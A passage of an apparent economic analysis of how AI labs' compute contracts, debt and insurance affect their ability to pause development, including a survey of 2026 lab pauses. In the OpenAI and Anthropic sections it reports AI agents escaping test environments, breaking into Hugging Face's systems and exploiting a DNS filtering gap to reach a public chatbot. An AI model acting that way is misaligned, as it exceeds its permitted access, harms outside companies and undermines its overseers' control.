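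Amazon offers up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion tied to milestones for computing capacity, which rewards Anthropic for taking delivery of chips, however it uses them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports from Amazon's accounts that the company's credit facility for Anthropic expires thirty months after a public listing, which would be May 2029. If Anthropic postponed new capacity for a year, it would have much less time left to draw the money. Neither offer is currently large enough to force Anthropic to add capacity without delay, because losing both would cost it at most $35 billion of possible funding, about a seventh of the cash it already has.

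Chips create a less formal deadline because they lose value as better ones arrive. If the work a chip can do is worth 30% less each year, the first year of a five-year lease provides 36% of the chip's total value for 20% of the rent. Leaving new chips idle for that year therefore costs considerably more than the rent, so the formula understates the cost of a delay that begins just after a large delivery. For chips that a lab owns, the fall in value takes the place of rent, and adding both would again double-count the loss.

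A ratings trigger is a clause that lets a lender charge more, demand collateral or ask for early repayment if a rating agency downgrades the borrower. A long pause could lead to a downgrade, so the lender's demands would come when the borrower's revenue was weak. Broadcom's notes for Anthropic's chip rent contain a related penalty. New notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%, according to Rijo. The difference is $40 million a year on each billion dollars of rent. A voluntary pause would not in itself breach the contract.

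### Terms that give a lab more time

The Broadcom notes also give Anthropic time, because they postpone the cash cost of its chip rent.

Exit rights reduce the cost of long delays but hardly affect the cost of short ones. If Anthropic gave SpaceXAI its 90 days' notice on the first day of a three-month pause, Anthropic would still owe payments for the whole pause. In a twelve-month pause, it would save nine months of payments, or about $28 billion at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month. For capacity with a notice period of *n* years, the idle cost stops growing once the notice runs out, so the first term of the formula becomes (1 − *f*) · *K* times the smaller of *d* and *n*.

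PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's capacity would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion, mainly for duplicate capacity and rebuilding its systems. That estimate assumed the original, smaller deal. Anthropic could avoid much of this expense if it gave up the capacity during a pause, but it would have to find new chips when it resumed, and a rival might have taken the old ones.

Anthropic's conditional commitments do little to help it wait, because most of the conditions concern the supplier. About $34.9 billion of its commitment to Lambda, a cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic can also cancel parts of its Microsoft contract that Microsoft has not delivered. It cannot use doubts about a model as grounds to cancel either commitment.

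The minimums in the Google and Amazon contracts may be more flexible than they look, depending on how often the suppliers check for a shortfall. If they check once a year, Anthropic could offset a three-month pause by using more in the other nine months. If they check only at the end of a seven- or ten-year contract, it could offset a year-long pause. If they check every month, it could offset neither pause.

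Anthropic also commits to some capacity in stages. At the dedicated sites where it leases its own chips, it secures the building and power early but defers the chip order "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to its filing. If it pauses before ordering, it pays for the building but not the chips. This is probably the most useful of these terms for a lab that expects it may need to slow down, though it helps only with capacity the lab has not yet ordered.

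### Would a government order excuse the payments?

Contracts often include a force majeure clause, which excuses or postpones a duty when an event outside a party's control prevents it from performing. A lab that chooses to pause cannot rely on this clause because the decision is within its control. A government order is outside the lab's control but may not prevent it from paying. If regulators banned a lab from training larger models, its suppliers could still deliver chips and the lab could still pay for them. Many commercial contracts also rule out force majeure as an excuse for not paying.

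Oracle invoked a similar clause in September 2026, after the electricity supply for a New Mexico data centre it had agreed to lease fell behind schedule. It sent the developer a force majeure notice. Dong reports that, according to people familiar with the project's loan, Oracle would still owe its lease payments even if the power never arrived. Oracle may dispute that. But if a tenant has to pay for a building without electricity, a lab that has working chips but is banned from training would have an even weaker case for stopping its payments.

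Under a doctrine called frustration of purpose, American courts can also release a party when an unforeseen event destroys the main purpose of a contract, but they apply it narrowly. A lab that could switch its chips from training to serving customers would lose less money during a pause, but it would also struggle to show that the contract had become pointless. Suppliers would add that anyone signing in 2026 could foresee regulation.

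If a government restricted AI labs, the wording of its order would largely determine who bore the cost. Anthropic's minimum payments depend on suppliers delivering the capacity. If an order capped the computing that cloud companies could provide to any lab, the lab would probably owe nothing for the undelivered part, and the suppliers and their lenders would take the loss. If an order barred a lab from training or releasing a model, the lab would still have to pay for its computing. The US export-control order of June 2026, which made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, was of this second kind. It probably excused no payments, because Anthropic's suppliers could still deliver. Fortune reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order.

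### Short horizons, and the case that debt imposes discipline

A company may hurry even when it has enough cash to wait. Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) models managers who care about today's share price as well as the company's long-run value. They can raise current profit by giving up a larger amount of future profit, and investors cannot see them do it. Investors expect every manager to do this, so they mark down reported profits. If one manager stopped, investors would still mark down the company's profits and it would look weaker than it is, so managers keep giving up future profit even though nobody gains from it.

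Suppose another round of safety tests would cut a lab's profit by $1 billion this quarter and prevent $2 billion of expected losses later. Investors see the profit but not the tests. If they assume that labs skip such tests, they may attribute the missing $1 billion to weak demand. If they also expect demand to stay weak, the lab's market value could fall by much more than $1 billion. Stein's argument concerns shareholders, but fixed payments make the problem worse. They turn a small shortfall in sales into a large one in profit, and they may force a lab to sell more shares, which makes its current share price more important.

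Investors disappointed by a delay could not easily replace the Anthropic managers who ordered it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company run by its co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the directors. Investors could still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make later fundraising more expensive.

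Douglas Diamond (1991), in *Debt Maturity Structure and Liquidity Risk*, studied borrowers who know more about their prospects than lenders do. A borrower that expects good news prefers a short loan, because it can refinance on better terms once the news is out. But if bad news arrives first, lenders may refuse to renew the loan even though the project is worth finishing. In Diamond's model, borrowers with the best credit ratings choose short-term debt, those in the middle choose long-term debt, and the weakest have to take short-term debt because nobody will lend to them for longer.

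Diamond's theory implies that a company's confidence in a project can make it harder for the company to postpone that project. A lab that stopped to investigate a model just before refinancing could not easily prove to lenders that the problem was minor. For now the risk mostly affects suppliers, since Anthropic has little conventional debt. Ortutay puts Anthropic's debt at $6.2 billion, which appears to be the interest-free loans from Amazon that Zinner describes. When the loans mature, Amazon can choose to recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

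Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986) that debt can benefit a company. Free cash flow is the money left after a company has funded every project likely to earn more than its cost of capital. Jensen thought managers tend to spend this money on expansion anyway, because larger companies bring them more power and often more pay. Debt forces them to pay it to lenders instead. His main example was the oil industry, where cash-rich companies kept exploring in the early 1980s even though the returns did not cover the cost. By this reasoning, a heavily indebted lab might skip a wasteful training run, which would slow the race a little.

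The argument fits a lab's computing contracts poorly. Interest payments take cash out of a company, whereas payments under a take-or-pay contract go toward more chips, which give a manager who wants to expand the capacity to do so. Jensen also thought debt mattered less for a fast-growing company with excellent projects and no spare cash, because such a company has to keep persuading investors to fund it. Anthropic was in that position for years, but after the November share sale it has far more cash than it needs for the next year's payments. It now has the spare cash that worried Jensen, and its contracts commit it to expanding.

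## What labs have done when slowing down was costly

If fixed payments discourage waiting, labs should slow down rarely, briefly and in ways that keep revenue coming in. The main interruptions of 2026 give some evidence:

| Lab and date | What stopped | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 June | Access to its two most advanced models | 19 days | US government order |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Some work on Astra, its next model | Under four weeks until release | Astra's possible hacking ability |
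| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Astra, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | An agent got past internet restrictions |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | One pretraining run | Six weeks | A voluntary step towards slower development |

Neither lab has given debt or computing payments as a reason for any of these decisions, and their critics have not produced evidence of a link. Anyone looking for a link has to infer it from the timing and cost of each decision.

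### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely.

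Anthropic still promises to delay a dangerous model in some circumstances. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant. If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. It makes no promise if a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz endorsed another commentator's view that Anthropic had "stopped pretending to have red lines" at which it would pause alone. Anthropic kept its appendix of competitor-related commitments when it revised the policy again in July.

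In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to provide the strongest protections. None of these concerns financing, though Anthropic did say that it had introduced its existing protections at a reasonable cost and that stricter ones might be more expensive. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

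*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* offers a financial explanation for why Anthropic dropped the promise. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation that same month, and each earlier loosening of the policy had also come at a higher valuation than the one before. SaferAI, which grades labs' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later.

The timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic's valuation was rising so steadily that almost any policy change would have coincided with an increase. The company also activated stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons during this period, in May 2025. Selling shares does not create a debt that would make a later pause harder to afford.

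Anthropic was also in a costly dispute that February. It had refused to give the US military blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company that was weakening its safety rules just to please investors would probably have avoided that fight. But Anthropic had just raised $30 billion and could afford to lose a customer.

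### Nineteen days without its best models

The US export-control order forced Anthropic's June withdrawal, so the withdrawal is better evidence of what a stop costs than of a lab's willingness to stop.

The lost sales are not public, but Anthropic's results give a rough upper limit. Its second-quarter revenue was about $11.5 billion, or $127 million a day, so 19 days without any sales would have cost it about $2.4 billion. The actual loss was smaller because it could still sell its older models. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter, and it still made an operating profit.

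Growth slowed in the third quarter. Some customers may have left during the withdrawal and not come back, but Mowshowitz mainly attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'.

Anthropic argued against the order, although it had raised the idea of a slowdown only days before. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a blog post in which the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public. The two positions are compatible, since the order restricted Anthropic and left its competitors free to take its customers, but a company that only wanted to protect its sales could also have taken both.

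### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in its Astra model. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was pausing some work and slowing the model down. OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's possible hacking ability on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Axios reported that month on a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

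By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance, so it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI put the model on sale on 3 September. The delay gave OpenAI time to prepare those safeguards, but it was short.

The September pause affected more of OpenAI's research. An agent working on a search task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI also abandoned the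 training run in which the incident happened and planned to start a new one, so it lost some of the computing it had already used.

OpenAI resumed frontier training without internet access, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company had also used its strongest models to look for ways out of the new environment, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

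The cost of the September pause is not public, but it was probably small next to OpenAI's yearly computing bill. If a lab used four fifths of its computing for research, as Anthropic did in early 2026, and left all of that idle for 11 days, it would waste about 2.4% of its yearly computing bill. OpenAI stopped work only on its most capable models, so it probably wasted a smaller share on idle chips, though the abandoned run added to the cost.

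Preparing to go public did not prevent OpenAI from pausing. But it chose a cheap way to pause, stopping research while it kept serving customers. It also had ordinary business reasons to stop, because another escape could have led to lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. The pauses did not obviously help its competitors. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, when OpenAI's pauses began.

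Anthropic took similar but less sweeping steps after its models got out of test environments and reached real companies' systems. 北京商报 reported that it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. Losing product engineers for a few months may hurt a lab that is short of computing power more than a brief pause in training, since the lab can use the freed chips to serve customers.

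### What the labs will do alone

In September, Dario Amodei proposed slowing the whole industry. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a more capable group of agents could have caused a catastrophe in an incident like the one at Hugging Face. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

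In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. Anthropic took some voluntary steps at once. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much some of these measures would delay dangerous AI. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress.

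| Measure | Who must act | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like employees' | Anthropic alone | No direct delay |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Anthropic alone | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | Anthropic alone, as an experiment | About 2 weeks, if kept up |
| The same wait, but 60–90 days | Government, by law | About 2 months |
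| Shared limits on the pace of progress | Rival labs, with government support | Not estimated |
| International agreement | The US, China and other governments | Not estimated |

The estimates are medians from a model whose results are very uncertain. Those for the two waiting periods are delays to the full automation of AI research, while the pretraining estimate covers dangerous capabilities more generally. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Lifland notes that Anthropic did not stop its other research during the six weeks, which helps explain why the effect is so small.

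The delay was probably cheap too. At next year's payment rate, Anthropic owes roughly $8 billion over six weeks. If it kept 90% of its chips busy with other work, the idle 10% would cost about $0.8 billion, or a third of 1% of its cash after the November share sale. Anthropic can therefore easily afford the steps it has taken alone. A 60-to-90-day ban on using new models for research would cost it more, and Amodei wants the law to impose that on everyone.

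OpenAI's leaders have taken much the same position. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) also covered his argument that labs may need to slow down. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed combining collective action among labs with government measures that change their incentives. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, according to Axios.

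### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company also warned that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Amodei's September essay proposed a way to prevent that. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down to investors both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

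Investors care whether safety work will slow a lab down. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to check whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what Anthropic earned from its most capable models. A shareholder who read the filing and the essays could reasonably expect Anthropic to use outside evaluators and accept modest delays, but not to pause for long unless its rivals did too.

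According to the prospectus, Anthropic may also default on other agreements, have to repay debts early and lose access to computing if it fails to meet certain obligations. A pause would have this effect only if the company ran so short of money that it missed a payment or broke a contract. Anthropic has enough cash that it is nowhere near that point now, but the risk would matter more after 2027.

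### Investors, rivals or China

Critics of the labs think the money at stake will always outweigh caution. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic need ever better models to justify multi-trillion-dollar valuations, and cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Governments have a financial interest too. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI.

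The pauses of 2026 show that some restraint is possible despite pressure from investors. Financial pressure may still limit how long a lab will wait. None of the voluntary pauses in the table lasted more than six weeks, and none interrupted service to existing customers.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The dispute with the US military is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss. But turning down a customer does not slow research, so a lab could make many such sacrifices and still race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

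The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's proposals are too weak. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said of pausing, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." These arguments would also apply to a lab with no debts or computing contracts.

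Fear of rivals explains the labs' public statements better than financing does. Anthropic named competitors when it dropped its pause commitment, and both labs have asked for limits that bind everyone. But public statements are limited evidence. If a lab's bills were making it less cautious, admitting this would alarm the public and its investors, so it would have every reason to talk about its rivals instead.

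### Telling a financing effect from competition

The two explanations make different predictions about what labs will do next:

| Situation | If payments hold labs back | If rivals hold labs back |
|---|---|---|
| All labs can slow down together | Labs remain reluctant | Labs mostly agree |
| A lab raises a lot of cash | It pauses for longer | Little change |
| Payments rise but the lab's lead does not change | It pauses for less time | Little change |
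| Google DeepMind and Anthropic face the same danger | Google waits longer | Both wait about as long |

A shared slowdown would be the best test of whether rivals or payments keep labs from slowing down. Amodei expects that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is plausible for the labs' positions relative to one another, but Anthropic's payments would still rise well above its current revenue after September 2027, even if every competitor slowed at the same rate. A lab worried only about rivals should welcome binding limits. A lab constrained by payments might support limits in principle but oppose any that slowed its sales. OpenAI's alleged lobbying fits the second pattern slightly, but companies resist audits for many reasons.

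Anthropic has already raised a lot of cash, and it announced its six-week delay after the November share sale. That order is consistent with Anthropic having waited until it could afford to slow down. But Anthropic had also seen AI progress speed up in the two months since Amodei's first essay, and one short delay is not enough evidence to tell which of the two led to the decision.

Google DeepMind is the natural comparison because its parent, Alphabet, can fund it from other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped in 2026, although they depend on outside investors and should have been the least willing to stop if financing were the main obstacle. Both had also suffered embarrassing security incidents, so a fair comparison would need a case in which Google faced a similar danger at about the same time. Google is also under some financial pressure, since it would lose money on its Anthropic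 shares if AI companies fell in value.

The labs' internal records would be better evidence than any of these comparisons. Under Anthropic's policy, its Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with its safety rules. If those reviews cover computing contracts, they could show whether anyone asked, before signing, how long the company could still afford to pause.

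## Why an indebted firm may spend too little on safety

Besides waiting, a lab can pay for better tests, tighter security or closer monitoring. Debt can discourage the lab's owners from spending on them, even when they are worth more than they cost.

Suppose a company is worth 100 if it avoids a disaster and 20 if it suffers one. The chance of a disaster is 10%, and the owners can spend 4 on a safety measure that cuts it to 4%. Without debt, the owners would bear the whole loss of 80. Lowering the chance by 6 percentage points is worth 0.06 × 80 = 4.8 to them, so they buy the measure.

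Now suppose the company owes 60. The owners keep 40 if there is no disaster. If there is one, the lenders take the remaining 20 and the owners get nothing. The owners have only 40 to lose, so the measure is worth 0.06 × 40 = 2.4 to them and they won't pay 4 for it. The lenders would gain the other 2.4, because a disaster would cost them 40 too.

| Debt | Owners' loss in a disaster | Value of the measure to owners | Value to lenders | Do the owners pay 4? |
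|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 4.8 | 0 | Yes |
| 10 | 80 | 4.8 | 0 | Yes |
| 30 | 70 | 4.2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 60 | 40 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No |
| 90 | 10 | 0.6 | 4.2 | No |

A debt of 10 doesn't affect the owners' choice, because the 20 left after a disaster would still repay it in full. Debt starts to distort the choice above 20, because a disaster would then leave the owners with nothing. Above about 33, they stop buying the safety measure.

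### Debt overhang

Economists call this problem debt overhang, when a company underinvests because part of the benefit would go to its existing lenders. In *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, Myers (1976) analysed a company whose only asset is an opportunity to invest. Without debt, its owners invest whenever the result is worth more than it costs. If they owe a debt that falls due after the investment decision, they invest only when the result is worth more than the cost and the debt combined. Myers thought the same reasoning applied to any optional spending that keeps a company valuable, including maintenance, research and staff training.

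Myers also found that lenders receive a larger share of the benefit when an investment makes the company less risky, as safety measures usually do. Suppose a new product costs 4, like the safety measure, and raises the company's value from 100 to about 105.3, but only if there is no disaster. The product and the safety measure would each add 4.8 to the company's value on average. Owners who owe 60 would keep all the gain from the product but only half the gain from the safety measure, so they would fund only the product. At a heavily indebted lab, this could shift spending from safety to capability.

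### Risk shifting

Owners may also take gambles that make the company worth less. Jensen and Meckling (1976) compared this to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a little of your own. They argued that the incentive to gamble is so strong that nobody would lend $100 million to a company whose owner had put in only $10,000.

Suppose the company in the example could rush out a product. Rushing would raise its value if no disaster happened from 100 to 104, but it would also raise the chance of disaster from 10% to 15%. The company's average value would fall from 92 to 91.4, so owners without debt would refuse. Owners who owed 60 would go ahead, because their average payoff would rise from 36 to 37.4. The lenders' average repayment would fall from 56 to 54.

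Lenders who foresee such behaviour will lend less, as Jensen and Meckling pointed out, so the owners bear the cost. Ignoring interest, lenders would advance 56 in return for a promise of 60 if they expected the owners to skip the safety measure, and 58.4 if they were sure the owners would buy it. The owners would then gain 2.4 from the larger loan and 2.4 from the measure, a total of 4.8 against its cost of 4. They would be better off if they could commit, before borrowing, to buying the measure, but once they have the money they would rather not pay for it.

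### Which AI companies have this problem

The neoclouds and special-purpose vehicles that supply computing are the most likely to have this problem, because they rely heavily on debt. Debt is about 90% of the value of Meta's Hyperion project, for instance. With that much debt, the owners in the example would value the safety measure at only 0.6. But suppliers do not decide how a lab tests its models. A neocloud's safety choices are mostly about how well it protects its buildings and networks, which matters to a lab if someone could steal its model from them.

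Anthropic's debt is about 3% of its equity value, even counting the loans on the chips and buildings it leases. A disaster would have to destroy nearly all of the company's value before lenders lost anything, so debt should hardly affect how much its shareholders want it to spend on safety.

Anthropic's computing contracts could matter more. If customers left after a disaster and Anthropic could not pay its suppliers, the suppliers would lose money much as lenders would, so they too would benefit from preventing the disaster. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments equal 38% of the sum of those commitments and its $1.5 trillion equity value. That is slightly above the 33% at which the owners in the example stop buying the safety measure, and it would rise to 55% if the share price halved. These percentages overstate the problem because many of the payments are years away, some are conditional,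 and suppliers could rent the chips to someone else.

### Harm to people outside the company

Suppose the disaster would also do 1,000 of harm to outsiders. The measure then prevents an average loss of 0.06 × 1,080 = 64.8, about sixteen times its cost. If the company doesn't have to compensate anyone, the measure is still worth only 4.8 to owners without debt, so they would refuse to buy it if it cost 10.

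Liability gives a company less reason to prevent harm if the company could not pay for that harm in full. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives two examples. The first is a person with $30,000, who has no more to lose from a liability of $100,000 than from one of $30,000. The second is an electric utility with $100 million of assets and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Such a company may take too little care, and it may build a plant that it should not build at all.

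The table shows the most that the owners in the example would pay for the measure:

| Debt | If the company owes victims nothing | If it is liable for all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 60 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Liability takes the last 20 from owners without debt after a disaster, so it raises what they would pay for safety by only 1.2. It has no effect on owners who owe 60, because a disaster would already leave them with nothing. Debt therefore makes liability a weaker deterrent, and even a debt of 10 reduces what the owners would pay for safety once the company is liable.

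Still, most of the problem would remain without debt. Paying off the debt of 60 would raise the most that a liable company's owners would pay for the measure from 2.4 to 6, which closes about 6% of the gap between 2.4 and the measure's full value of 64.8. The figure of 1,000 is not absurdly large for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion. If AI helped someone cause a pandemic of that size, the losses would be about seven times Anthropic's value.

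The example also illustrates Shavell's point about the nuclear plant. Without the measure, the company is worth an average of 92 to its owners and lenders but causes outsiders an average of 100 in harm. Society would be better off if the company did not operate, but its owners would make money by operating. With the measure, the benefits exceed the costs by 52.8. A lab likewise has to decide whether to build a dangerous model at all and how carefully to test it.

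Shavell found that a negligence rule works better than strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. If courts treated the safety measure as proper care, owners without debt would pay up to 6.8 for it, but owners who owed 60 would still pay at most 2.4.

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do can also spend too much on precautions. Its victims cannot collect money it has already spent on them, so they bear part of the cost. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this can happen when precautions make an accident less likely, but not when they only make it less severe. This overspending is unlikely to matter much when the possible harm is ten times the company's value.

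### Could lenders insist on safety?

In the example, lenders owed 60 could offer to pay 2 towards the measure, which would leave them and the owners each better off by 0.4. Myers agreed that such deals are possible but thought them costly, partly because lenders cannot trust managers' estimates of what an investment is worth. The deal would not be worth making if negotiating it cost more than the combined gain of 0.8.

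Lenders could instead write a covenant when they make the loan. Jensen and Meckling thought covenants that fully protected lenders would have to be "incredibly detailed" and would leave the lenders practically running the company. Myers doubted that anyone could enforce a promise to make every worthwhile investment, because managers could avoid one by giving a pessimistic estimate of its value. A promise to let an outside evaluator test each model before release would be much easier to check, but lenders would demand it only to protect their own money. Even if lenders and owners cooperated perfectly, they would pay no more than 4.8 for a measure worth 64.8 to society, unless the company were liable for the harm.

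There seems to be no public example of an AI loan that requires the borrower to test its models or limit what they can do, though private agreements may contain such terms. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), for a loan of up to $3.1 billion to one of its subsidiaries, defines the role of a technical adviser and includes schedules on insurance, environmental matters and chip depreciation, as well as standard forms for reporting on operations and construction. No schedule or form has a title that refers to AI safety, which is unsurprising for a company that rents out chips.

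A loan to a lab would be a better place to look for relevant covenants. Davis Polk's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility* describes a loan to the lab that is now SpaceXAI, secured on its assets and intended for working capital and general purposes, but does not list the covenants. Smaller loans can be just as hard to check. BTW Media reported that neither the lender Upper90 nor the company borrowing from it to buy AI chips had published their agreement.

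Lawyers' advice suggests that lenders mainly want to know whether they will be repaid. The law firm Sidley describes financial covenants for AI companies as an early warning of financial distress. Goulston & Storrs' *Lenders Beware* tells lenders to examine how a borrower trains and maintains its models as part of assessing credit risk. Financial covenants alone would not reveal that a model was dangerous, because the company's accounts could still look healthy. But loan agreements commonly require borrowers to obey the law, so if governments made safety tests compulsory, a lab that skipped them could also breach its loan agreements.

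### What a valuable company has to lose

The value of 100 in the example includes the future profits investors expect. If the company were worth 500 without a disaster and still 20 after one, owners who owed 60 would have 440 to lose and would pay up to 26.4 for the measure.

Anthropic's shareholders have a lot to lose. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and at $1.5 trillion in November. Cutting the chance of losing all of that by one percentage point would have been worth about $10 billion to shareholders in May and $15 billion in November. An analyst at Morningstar expects AI agents' failures to hurt investors through legal liability and tighter regulation, so even an accident that mainly harms outsiders could be expensive for a lab.

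Managers and customers also have reasons to want a company to survive. Jensen and Meckling noted that managers who might lose their jobs in a bankruptcy may avoid risks that shareholders would like them to take, and that computer buyers worry about whether the manufacturer will be around to maintain their machines. Businesses that build products on a lab's models have similar worries.

This is a strong argument that debt won't make today's most valuable labs careless. It is weaker for a lab whose value depends on staying ahead, because shareholders could lose more from a precaution that let a rival overtake the lab than from the accident the precaution prevented. The argument fails if nobody could trace the harm to the lab's model.

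### Insurance

An insurer that charged careful labs less could make safety profitable. In the example, insuring outsiders against the full 1,000 of harm would cost at least 100 without the safety measure and 40 with it. Any owner buying this insurance would spend 4 on the measure to save 60. But the owners would not buy the insurance voluntarily, because it would cost at least 40 and protect only the 20 they would have left after a disaster.

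Shavell therefore considered making insurance compulsory. This works if insurers can see how careful a company is and set its premium accordingly. If they cannot, the company has even less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also examined rules requiring a company to hold a minimum amount of assets. These rules ensure that its owners have at least that much to lose, but may exclude small companies whose activities would benefit society.

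Insurers currently offer little protection against an AI catastrophe. Trout and colleagues found that specialised AI policies cover at most $50 million, about 0.003% of Anthropic's equity value, while many general insurers are excluding AI risks. The researchers think insurers could offer billions of dollars in coverage by 2030 if they work together. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for a company that develops standards for AI insurance and would benefit if the market grew.

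Insurance could also give lenders a way to influence safety. Trout and colleagues recall that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover that many bank loans required. Airlines and builders could not meet the terms of their loans, which grounded flights and halted major construction projects. If lenders required labs to carry AI insurance, insurers could refuse to cover a lab that failed a safety test, and the lab would breach the terms of its loans.

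For larger disasters, Trout and colleagues point to the American Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. Each nuclear company has a reason to care about the others' safety because it would help pay for their accidents. But the two private layers would cover only about 0.1% of a $10 trillion loss. For harm on that scale, Shavell's suggestion of regulating safety directly is more promising, because a company would have to take the required precautions however little it could pay afterwards. Regulators would need to know which precautions to require.

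## Evidence on debt and safety from other industries

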